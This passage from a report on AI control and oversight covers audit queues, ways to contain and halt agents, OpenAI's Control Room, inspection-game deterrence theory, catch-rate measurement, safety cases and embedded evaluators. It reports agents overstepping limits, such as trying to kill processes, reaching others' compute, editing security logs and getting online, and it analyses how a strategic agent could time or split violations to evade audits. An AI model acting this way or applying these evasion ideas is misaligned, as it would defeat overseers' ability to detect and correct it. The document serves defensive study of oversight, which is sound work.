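Working hours can matter even more. At a threshold of 70, the software company's monitor raises 407 flags a day, or about 17 an hour if its agents work around the clock. Its 16 engineers can audit 64 an hour, but if they all work the same eight-hour day, about 271 flags are waiting each morning. Clearing them takes nearly six hours, and the average flag waits more than seven. If 15 of the engineers worked in three shifts of five, the average time to a verdict would be about 28 minutes, including the 15-minute audit. The company would have to pay people to work at night, but it could then hold actions that it couldn't reasonably delay for seven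 hours.

### What to do when the queue overflows

When the reviewer falls behind, the easiest remedy is to work faster. Cutting the average review from 2.4 minutes to 2 raises capacity to 30 an hour, and with 24 flagged cases arriving an hour, the average time to a verdict falls from an hour to 10 minutes. A chart of waiting times would show this improvement but not what the reviewer has stopped reading.

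The company can slow its agents instead. If they work at five sixths of their normal speed, arrivals fall from 24 an hour to 20 and the average time to a verdict falls to 12 minutes. The company loses a sixth of the agents' output, but the reviews stay as careful as before.

It can also bring in engineers from other teams, who will have less practice and will have to put off their own work. Or the reviewer can take the most dangerous cases first, which shortens their wait and lengthens it for the rest. If the queue never clears, some cases at the back will never get a verdict.

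Raising the threshold also sends fewer cases to audit, but the monitor then misses more harm. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of pieces of work in five months and raised only about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or around seven a day. Many of these came from deliberate tests by staff, and nothing from real use reached the highest severity level. Two teams can easily examine seven cases a day, but we can't tell from the low number how much the monitor missed.

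The company needs a default for held actions that nobody audits in time. Of 100 average flagged actions, about 0.9 are harmful. Releasing all 100 unread would cost about $89,000 in expected losses, and blocking them all would cost about $99,000 if blocking a harmless action costs $1,000, as before. A single default for every action makes little sense when the two totals are so close. The company should block actions it could not undo, release the rest, and audit those when the queue is shorter.

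### From slowing an agent to stopping it

About 99 percent of flags are false, so anything the company does to an agent before the verdict will usually affect one that has done nothing wrong. Early responses should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. The containment ladder that Bengio and colleagues describe follows this pattern, and they advise companies that use agents to match each intervention to the severity of what the monitor detected.

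The mildest response is to limit how often the agent can use its tools. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds runs 72 commands during a 12-minute wait, while one limited to a command a minute runs 12. This reduces harm that builds up over many steps, but it's little use if the next command would delete a database.

Cutting access deals with that danger if the company knows what is at risk. The company can withdraw one permission, as the engineer did with the logging settings, and let the agent continue with the rest of its task. If nobody can tell which resource is in danger, pausing the whole agent is safer. A pause preserves the agent's work, so a false alarm only delays the task. But the pause should come between steps where possible, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it unusable. Bengio and colleagues also recommend being able to redirect an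 agent in the middle of a task, which is often sufficient when the agent has misunderstood a request.

Stopping the agent leaves its past actions in place. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus cites a risk framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that calls for mandatory undo and immediate rollback, a return to an earlier saved state. It also cites Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. Grouping matters because actions can depend on each other. If an agent renames a column in a database and updates the program that reads it, reversing only one change breaks the program.

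The company may have to restore the agent's memory too. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to save checkpoints of it, because what an agent has stored can affect its later behaviour. An agent that wrongly recorded that nobody needed the security log might make the same edit again if its memory weren't restored. However, restoring last night's copy of a system also discards the good work everyone has done since.

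According to the companion report, whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing the agent's effects. That may be the company using the agent, the cloud provider or both. They should agree beforehand on who is responsible, because an engineer who discovers during an incident that only the provider can restore the database will lose valuable time.

The last step in the escalation is a kill switch with no way to resume. Singapore's guidance recommends running it on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. Shutting down one agent may leave its background tasks and other agents it started still running, and its passwords still valid. Bengio and colleagues say that future work on retiring agents should study, among other problems, how to deal with these and how to preserve the evidence.

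Stopping many agents at once holds up work, and restarting them takes effort. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards.

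### How OpenAI paused a model and brought it back

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes one such response from pause to restart. The company had given a limited number of staff access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after it saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured.

OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, so it trained the new model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of single actions. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to look more closely. If it was a false alarm, the user can let the model continue.

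Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting their deliberately cautious first version to interrupt people less.

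The order of these steps is sensible, especially restoring access for a few people before many. But OpenAI published no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and it judged the severity of the missed cases itself. The user who wanted the task done also decides whether a paused session continues. When the possible harm goes beyond that user's own work, a company could have someone else decide.

### Stopping model output within 35 seconds

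In November 2026 OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops jobs. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in a job and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

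If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. A fault in the safety system can therefore halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research, though OpenAI can tolerate such an interruption more easily than a hospital could. By November the system covered all of that research, and the company was extending it to other research jobs.

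An agent that runs a command every ten seconds could run three more before the halt. Refusing further output also doesn't end a program the agent has already started or undo anything it has done, so the company still needs ways to do both.

The steps before the halt order can take much longer than the halt itself. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to check the most serious alerts. Almost an hour could therefore pass before anyone gave the order, about a hundred times as long as the halt. Stan (2026) reported in September on an actual response that took even longer, in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

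Automatic stops can remove most of that time when an event is clear and serious enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. People can then investigate while the job is stopped.

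### Investigating and reporting

An investigation should start before the company cleans up, because restoring an old copy of a system can erase the evidence. The engineer in the login example would first save the log and the agent's memory, then search for other agents that had edited logging settings. If several had, a shared instruction might be the cause, and correcting it would be better than withdrawing permissions one agent at a time. Correcting the instruction would also be safer than training the agents to avoid the monitor's flags, which could teach them to hide the behaviour.

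Most flags need no more than this, and many need less. If the auditor finds the behaviour harmless, a note in the log is enough, while a serious violation may justify an investigation as large as METR's. The company should decide beforehand who is told about each kind of case. Users need to know when an agent has changed or deleted their work, and the security team needs to know about any violation that could affect other systems.

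OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its guidelines for this documentation include investigations of misalignment incidents. Under such a rule, an unexplained incident could delay the next training run, which gives a developer a commercial reason to find out what happened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also covers incident response and disclosure.

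## What audits can do when the audited system may act strategically

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the share of actions that are harmful doesn't depend on who is checking or how. This assumption suits an agent that misreads requests or makes clumsy edits, but AI control also has to allow for an agent whose behaviour depends on how it expects people to check it.

Suppose an inspector visits a factory every tenth day. If faults occur at random, the inspector will be there for about a tenth of them, and the same number of visits on random days would work equally well. But if the manager breaks rules deliberately and knows the schedule, the scheduled visits will catch none of the violations, while random visits will still catch about a tenth. The software company already needs random audits to measure what its monitor misses. Random audits also prevent a strategic party from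 predicting when it will be checked and timing its violations accordingly.

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied this problem for the research organisation RAND. An agreement might limit weapons production or ban nuclear tests, and allow an inspector to examine a fixed number of assembly-line items or seismic events. Dresher assumed that the inspected side may tamper with the whole population from which the inspector samples, to make detection less likely. Ordinary quality control can ignore this possibility because manufacturing defects are not attempts to evade inspection.

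Dresher's model was an early inspection game. In this kind of game-theory model, one side decides when to inspect, the other decides whether to break a rule, and the results depend on both decisions. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys how the idea spread from arms control to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

### Why some passengers travel without a ticket

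Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the basic game with ticket checks on public transport. Suppose a fare is €3 and the fine for travelling without a ticket is €60. Leaving conscience aside, a passenger who doesn't pay loses, on average, €60 times the probability of a check. If that probability is 5 percent, the average loss is €3, the same as the fare.

If a check costs the transport company €1.50, it pays for itself only when at least 2.5 percent of passengers have no ticket. The game is in a Nash equilibrium when the company checks 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent of passengers don't pay, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

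Oddly, the share of passengers who cheat depends on what a check costs the company, while the share the company checks depends on what cheating costs the passenger. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) finds the same pattern in a model of tax audits: when audits become more expensive, more people evade tax, but the agency is just as likely to audit a suspicious return.

The game also shows why the number of violations that inspectors catch is a poor measure of their value. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that if the inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and the fines would bring in nothing. (Munich's rate of checks was in fact close to the one the model recommends. Avenhaus suggests that the fines fell short partly because the checks were not purely random.)

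### The audit rate that removes the gain

The same reasoning gives the share of actions a company would have to audit to deter violations. Let *g* be what the inspected party gains from an undetected violation, and *b* the penalty it suffers if an auditor catches the violation. Let *d* be the auditor's catch rate and *r* the share of actions the company audits at random.

An auditor detects a violation with probability *rd*, in which case the party loses *b*. Otherwise it gains *g*. On average, a violation therefore brings

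(1 − *rd*) × *g* − *rd* × *b* = *g* − *rd* × (*g* + *b*)

Complying brings nothing, so the gain from a violation disappears when *rd* × (*g* + *b*) = *g*. The audit rate that achieves this is

*r* = *g* ÷ (*d* × (*g* + *b*))

If the gain is 1, the penalty 4 and the catch rate 80 percent, the break-even audit rate is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 5), or 25 percent. At any higher rate, violations lose more than they gain on average. Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms control, where a state complies if the probability of detection exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the sanction. In the tax model of Graetz and colleagues, the catch rate is 100 percent. If understating income would save someone $1,000 in tax and the fine is $3,000, auditing a quarter of suspicious returns is enough for people who are indifferent to risk.

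| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Audit rate that removes the gain, at a catch rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 99 | 1.25% |
| 9 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0 | none (the formula gives 125%) |

With no effective penalty, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ *d*, so the company would have to audit every action and recognise every violation, and even then the party would lose nothing by trying.

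The software company's 500 daily audits cover 0.5 percent of its agents' 100,000 actions. If it chose them all at random, a penalty would have to be 249 times the gain to deter anyone. Auditing flagged actions is far more effective, because deterrence depends on the probability that someone audits the violation itself. At a threshold of 70, the monitor flags 70 percent of harmful actions. Engineers audit every flag and recognise 80 percent of the harmful actions they audit, so the probability of detection is 56 percent. A penalty of about 0.8 times the gain would then be enough. However, the 70 percent figure is optimistic for a strategic system.

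False alarms weaken deterrence, because a party that may suffer the penalty anyway has less reason to comply. If auditors wrongly condemn a share *h* of the harmless actions they examine and impose the same penalty for them, the required rate rises to *g* ÷ (*d* × (*g* + *b*) − *h* × *b*). In the example with a penalty of 4, it rises from 25 to 31 percent if auditors condemn 20 percent of harmless actions, the same share of healthy scans that the radiologists misread.

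A budget that pays for slightly less than the required audit rate can be much worse than one that pays for slightly more. In the simplest model of Graetz and colleagues, every strategic taxpayer with something to hide evades if the tax agency can't afford the required rate. This sudden drop in compliance seems to result mostly from the model's assumption that income is either high or low. When people can choose how much to understate their income, a smaller audit budget lowers compliance gradually. Even in the simple model, audits that fail to deter violations still catch some of them. A company that audits 20 percent of actions instead of 25 still catches 16 percent of violations.

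### Threats and commitments

An inspector who wants everyone to comply has to keep inspecting even when everyone complies. If the transport company announced that it would check 6 percent of passengers, they would all do better to pay the fare. The checks would then bring in no fines, and the treasurer would want to reduce the number of checks. Once passengers expected fewer checks, some would stop paying again.

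Graetz and colleagues call a tax agency's promise of a high audit rate an "empty threat". Once the returns are in, the agency has a reason to do fewer audits than it promised, and taxpayers can foresee this. Graetz and colleagues therefore exclude such promises from their model, in which some evasion always remains.

Other models assume that the inspector can make a binding commitment, which is called inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game in this way. The inspector has fewer inspections than days, and the inspected party can count how many have been used. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the inspected party complies as long as any inspections remain. Without a commitment, it sometimes violates, even though the inspector's schedule is the same.

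The best schedule depends on the penalty. If an inspector has one inspection for three days and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from it, the inspector should come on the first day with a probability of 25 percent, on the second with 25 percent and on the third with 50 percent. The last day gets more weight because an early inspection leaves the remaining days unprotected. Von Stengel also proves that, if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its gain, the best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other side intends or has already got away with, numbers an inspector usually doesn't know.

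The practical lesson for the software company is to set a minimum audit rate that managers can't quietly reduce after a year without a serious violation. This commitment would certainly influence people, such as an engineer tempted to give an agent more access than the rules allow, but it is much less clear whether it would influence the agent.

### Whether penalties deter an AI model

Deterrence requires a party that expects a penalty, wants to avoid it and changes its behaviour as a result. Taxpayers usually meet these conditions because they know about fines and don't want to lose money. The obvious penalties for an AI model are retraining and shutdown, but nobody knows whether either would deter it.

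The agent that learned to go to the coin's old position would have gone there at any audit rate, because it wasn't weighing consequences. A more capable model might understand that a violation could lead to retraining and still be indifferent to being retrained. Or it might have aims that retraining would change, and avoid violations to protect them. Developers can't yet identify a model's aims reliably enough to tell these cases apart, so they can't estimate *b*. They also can't assume that a penalty that influences one model will influence its successor.

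A heavier penalty could even make matters worse. Avenhaus notes that a party that has decided to break the rules wants the lowest possible chance of detection, especially when it has more to lose. The company may also be unwilling to carry out the threat, because shutting down a model that does useful work for thousands of customers would cost it a great deal. Its threat to do so over a small violation may therefore be as empty as the tax agency's.

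Good behaviour does not show that audits deter violations. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, observes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, and asks whether anyone can quantify how much of this compliance is due to inspections. Graetz and colleagues address this by dividing taxpayers into strategic ones and "habitual compliers", who report honestly whatever the audit rate. An agent that has never committed a violation could belong to either group.

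The company should therefore justify its audits mainly by the harm they catch and repair. This affects the budget, because deterrence accounts for much of the value of auditing people. Alm, Jackson and McKee cite an econometric study by Dubin, Graetz and Wilde of US states from 1977 to 1986, which found that every $1 raised by tax audits came with an additional $6. If the software company assumed a similar effect, each audit would seem seven times as valuable, and the company would audit actions with as little as a 1 in 11,200 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 1,600 before. If its agents did not respond to audits, most of the extra audits would cost more than they saved.

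Retraining and shutdown are useful even if they don't deter agents from misbehaving. Shutting down an agent stops it from doing further damage. Retraining may correct the fault, though it might only hide it.

Von Stengel's model includes a case like this, in which catching a violation ends the game but carries no further penalty. The best schedule then makes every possible set of inspection days equally likely. If the inspector can inspect on two days out of ten and recognises every violation, a single violation succeeds 80 percent of the time. A party that breaks the rule every day succeeds fewer than three times on average before the inspector stops it.

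### Many small violations and one large one

Audits are much more likely to catch a system that commits many violations than one that commits a single violation. If each violation has an independent 10 percent chance of detection, the chance that all *n* go unnoticed is 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of violations | Probability that auditors notice at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
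| 44 | 99% |

Suppose an agent could cause $20,000 of damage either through 20 violations of $1,000 each or all at once, and that auditors can repair any damage they catch. If the company stops the agent as soon as it notices a violation, about eight of the 20 small violations succeed on average, costing $7,900. The single large violation costs $18,000 on average. If its damage is irreversible, an audit afterwards can't reduce the $20,000 cost, so the company should hold irreversible actions until someone has approved them.

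Catching one small violation may also help the company find and reverse the others. After a single irreversible act, the company can only prevent a repetition.

If a company has a 10 percent chance of detecting each violation, it has an 88 percent chance of detecting at least one of 20, provided that the detections are independent. They often are not, because 20 similar violations may all look harmless to the same monitor. Suppose that the company cannot detect half of all kinds of violation and has a 20 percent chance of detecting each violation of the other kinds. The average is still 10 percent, but the chance of detecting at least one of 20 violations of the same kind falls to 49 percent. Combining audits that work in different ways, such as random audits and audits of flagged behaviour, makes it less likely that an entire series goes unnoticed.

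Some large harms need many steps, and these are easier to prevent than the table's first row suggests. Von Stengel gives the example of a state that steals nuclear material a little at a time and gets the greatest reward only when it has enough for a bomb. If that took 20 thefts, each with a 10 percent chance of detection, the state would have only a 12 percent chance of completing them all undetected. A company can use permissions to create the same advantage. If an agent can copy a whole customer database with one command, auditors get only one chance to notice, probably too late. Limiting the agent to 100 customer records per request gives them many chances, because stealing the whole database then takes many requests.

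### A tax-audit experiment in Denmark

Testing whether audits deter cheating requires varying the threat of an audit at random and comparing what people do. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports such an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

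The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties report directly to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers report themselves. Overall evasion was modest because self-reported income is a small part of total Danish income.

The earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected declarations of income that third parties had reported, where there was hardly any evasion left to deter. Kleven and colleagues conclude that the usual model of a rational tax evader explains these results once it distinguishes between the two kinds of income. Someone who understates a salary contradicts the employer's report, so the probability of detection is close to 1 and hardly any penalty is needed, which means that many Danes who appear unwilling to cheat may just have no way to do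 it undetected.

The letters sent at random are strong evidence that the threat of an audit changes what taxpayers do. The gap in underreporting between salary and business income is less conclusive, because nobody assigned people at random to earn a salary or run a business. Auditors can also miss unreported cash, as Graetz and colleagues point out, so the true gap is probably wider.

For AI agents, the equivalent of an employer's report is a record that the agent doesn't produce, such as the harness's log of the agent's commands, a payment provider's list of transactions or a database's change history. For every task, a program can compare these records with the agent's account of its work, so people need to look only at the differences. This raises the probability of detection even if the agent doesn't care about penalties, in which case a threat would have no effect.

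The analogy is limited because an employer knows an employee's salary and can report it, but no outside party can report whether an edit to a security log was harmful. A record can show that the agent made the edit, but a person still has to judge whether the task called for it. A mismatch between a reported salary and a tax return is a clear reason to ask questions, whereas an agent that gives a complete and accurate account of a harmful action creates no mismatch. The Danish letters worked on people who could read them, believed them and had money to lose, so the experiment provides no evidence that warning an AI agent about audits would change its behaviour.

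Independence is also harder to secure. Danish employers keep their own accounts, which their staff usually can't alter, whereas an agent may work on the same systems that record its actions. The login agent's edit would have stopped one of the company's own logs. A log that an agent can change is closer to self-reported income than to an employer's report, so the company should keep at least one complete record on a system that none of its agents can access.

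## How to tell whether the arrangement works

Suppose two companies each confirm two violations by their agents in a month. If the first company catches 68 percent of violations and the second catches 5 percent, about three violations took place at the first and about 40 at the second. If both had confirmed none, then by the rule of three the first could be 95 percent confident that no more than about four violations had occurred, and the second that no more than about 60 had.

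A falling count is ambiguous too. If the software company's engineers used to find 7.2 harmful actions a day and now find four, the agents may be behaving better, or the monitor's catch rate may have dropped from 90 to 50 percent while the agents behaved as before. To tell these apart, the company has to measure how well it detects harm separately from how much harm it finds.

### Four things to measure

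An auditor can recognise a harmful action only if the monitor saw it and flagged it, so the rates for these stages multiply:

share of harmful actions caught = monitoring coverage × monitor's catch rate × auditors' catch rate

With monitoring coverage of 95 percent and catch rates of 90 percent for the monitor and 80 percent for the auditors, the company catches about 68 percent of harmful actions. (The 7.2 a day assumed that the monitor saw everything.)

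| Stage | Rate | Harmful actions left, of 10 a day | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees the action | 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 8.55 | 0.95 |
| An auditor recognises it | 80% | 6.84 | 1.71 |

More than half of the missed cases are missed at the audit. Raising the auditors' catch rate to 90 percent would raise the overall catch rate to 77 percent, while perfect monitoring coverage would raise it only to 72. A company that measured only its monitor would probably spend money improving the monitor when improving the audits would help more.

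The calculation assumes that engineers audit every flag. If they audited only a random half, the total would fall to 34 percent. The company has to measure each rate on the actions that reach that stage. Auditors might do worse on the harmful actions that the monitor missed, but they never see those actions, so this doesn't affect the total.

Monitoring coverage is easy to overestimate. The multiplication is accurate only if harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work, but the unmonitored 5 percent may well consist of new tools and hurried experiments. If half of all harmful actions happened there, the company would catch only 36 percent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives incomplete coverage as an example of a risk that depends as much on a company's procedures as on its model. The company can check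 its coverage by comparing the monitor's records with an independent count, such as the model supplier's bill.

How useful it is to recognise 68 percent of harmful actions depends on response time. If the company acts soon enough to prevent the damage in three quarters of those cases, it prevents the damage from about 51 percent of harmful actions. The company should measure response time from when the agent acts until it can do no more harm, and record both the average time and the share of responses that come too late.

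### Seeded cases and their margin of error

Seeded cases can keep auditors alert. They also let the company measure catch rates directly, because it knows which of them are harmful. If testers place 60 harmful actions among the agents' real work and the monitor flags 57, the measured catch rate is 95 percent. Another 60 cases might give a slightly different rate, so the company needs a range of plausible catch rates.

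The usual choice is a 95 percent confidence interval, which here runs from about 86 to 99 percent. A monitor with a catch rate at the lower end would have only a 2.5 percent chance of flagging 57 or more of the 60, and one at the upper end would have only a 2.5 percent chance of flagging 57 or fewer.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags 57 of 60 | 95% | 86–99% |
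| Auditors recognise 46 of those 57 | 81% | 68–90% |
| Monitor and auditors together catch 46 of 60 | 77% | 64–87% |
| Monitor flags 228 of 240 | 95% | 91–97% |

Using four times as many cases makes the interval about half as wide. At $50 each, the 57 audits cost $2,850, so most companies could afford to repeat the test every month. They could then combine the results, as long as nothing important had changed between tests.

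The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the cases are independent. If the testers had written ten versions each of six ideas, they would have learned little more than whether the monitor flags those six ideas. The interval also applies only to the kinds of case that the testers imagined. Suppose those kinds make up 80 percent of real harmful actions, and the monitor flags 95 percent of them but only 20 percent of the rest. Its true catch rate is then 80 percent, well below the interval.

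More cases of the same kinds would narrow the interval without correcting any bias in the estimate. It is better to have several teams write cases separately and to withhold some of the cases from whoever adjusts the monitor. Testers should also send cases through every route that agents use, because cases sent only through routes the monitor is known to cover can't reveal gaps in coverage.

### Replaying past incidents

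Past incidents partly make up for the testers' lack of imagination, because they include behaviour that nobody expected. A company can replay an incident in two ways. It can give the saved record to a new monitor and see whether the monitor flags it. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it tests only the monitor. Or the company can rebuild the situation and run the agent again with the new safeguards in place. This tests the whole protocol, but the agent may behave differently the second time.

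OpenAI used the second method before it restored staff access to its long-running model. It concedes in a footnote that the model would not necessarily repeat the unwanted action, because of randomness and imperfections in the rebuilt environments. A rerun that triggers no safeguard may therefore mean only that the model didn't misbehave. The company should count only the reruns in which the agent misbehaved and calculate what share of those the safeguards caught. If an agent misbehaves in six of 20 reruns and the safeguards catch all six, the 95 percent interval for that share still extends down to 54 percent.

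The misses that OpenAI rated as low-severity included a command that would have tried to end every process the model was allowed to end, but it timed out before running. In another, the model tried without a good reason to connect to other employees' computing resources, but failed. Those ratings are defensible if severity means the damage done, but what an action could have done matters more for judging a safeguard, since the next such command may not time out.

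Replaying past incidents also overstates how well a monitor works if developers built it in response to those incidents. Keeping a few incidents out of development gives a fairer test. Even then, the record contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so replay is least informative about the kinds of behaviour that the company has always missed.

### Adversarial exercises

In an adversarial exercise, a team acts as a system trying to do harm unnoticed, and the company counts how many of the team's attempts the protocol catches. The catch rate will usually be lower than for ordinary seeded cases, because the team can learn from its failures. It is also more relevant to AI control, which has to allow for a system that learns from its failures too.

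One successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a hundred failures show only that this team did not find one with the time and knowledge it had. A company that reports such an exercise should therefore say who took part, how long they had and what they knew about the monitor. It should repeat the exercise when it adopts a more capable model, since the new model might find a weakness the team missed.

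OpenAI recently had METR stress-test its monitoring and has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outside testers help because people who built a monitor tend to test it against the problems they had in mind when they built it.

### How audit evidence enters a safety case

To judge whether the system is safe enough to use, a company also needs an argument that connects these measurements to the harm it is worried about. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce and share them, and to consider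 using them to check compliance with future regulation.

The software company might want to argue that its coding agents are unlikely to do damage it can't repair. It would break that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees at least 95% of actions | Comparison with the model supplier's bill | A new tool that the monitor can't see |
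| The monitor flags at least 86% of the harmful actions it sees | 57 of 60 seeded cases | An incident of a kind that no tester imagined |
| Auditors recognise at least 68% of the harmful actions flagged | 46 of 57 seeded cases | A heavier workload or many new auditors |
| The company can undo what gets through | Permission settings and practice runs at restoring data | An agent with access to customers' money |

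Using the low end of each interval, which is the cautious choice, gives a catch rate of about 56 percent instead of 68. This is pessimistic, since both rates are unlikely to be at the bottom of their ranges. But if nearly half of all harmful actions might get through, the safety case depends heavily on the last claim, about permissions and backups, and the audits can't make up for it if those are weak.

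The third column matters because a safety case can go out of date. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. The framework also describes a level of capability at which monitoring a model and its chain of thought can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. At that level, high catch rates on seeded cases would no longer support the second claim in the table. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control levels exploratory.

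### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. 卜 reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the company was putting its guidelines for reinforcement learning into practice internally when it published them.

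The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. For monitoring, OpenAI wants a high catch rate on known kinds of misaligned behaviour and an automatic pause when nobody answers a priority alert in time. It also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, evaluation and internal use, which would let investigators reliably replay the agents' actions.

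A second person then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can reportedly veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the contents. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to start pausing every affected run immediately.

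The dissent report is a good idea because a team that wants to continue training will tend to read its own evidence generously. The single veto guards against the same bias, since one doubtful leader doesn't have to persuade the others. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and the people best placed to find a flaw know that reporting it could stop months of work. The phrase "known kinds" is also a large qualification, because a monitor could meet the standard while missing everything that OpenAI has not yet seen.

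### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have fewer reasons to want a particular answer, but until recently many tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal very little about whether a company's monitors cover its internal work or whether anyone responds to the alerts.

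Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate.

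*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself, but her point is sound, because six people could read internal documents for months and still not know the monitor's catch rate.

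### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026, with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, each of which has a different task.

METR's investigation comes closest to measuring what the monitors miss. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access, which includes the monitoring records for that run, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

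Investigators could use a search like this to estimate the monitor's catch rate on real behaviour. If they found 20 cases of misbehaviour without using the monitor's flags, and the monitor had flagged 14 of them, they would estimate its catch rate at roughly 70 percent. The estimate would probably be too high, because obvious cases are easier for both the investigators and the monitor to find. But unlike an estimate from a seeded test, it wouldn't depend on anyone guessing beforehand what the misbehaviour would look like.

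Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them aligned or under control. The team will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If that reasoning were not detectable, monitors that read a chain of thought could miss subversion, and a clean record during internal use would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

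Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what Transluce can access, including a handful of models, their unedited chains of thought, many past transcripts and safety case documentation. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire, by contrast, will use its interpretability tools mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

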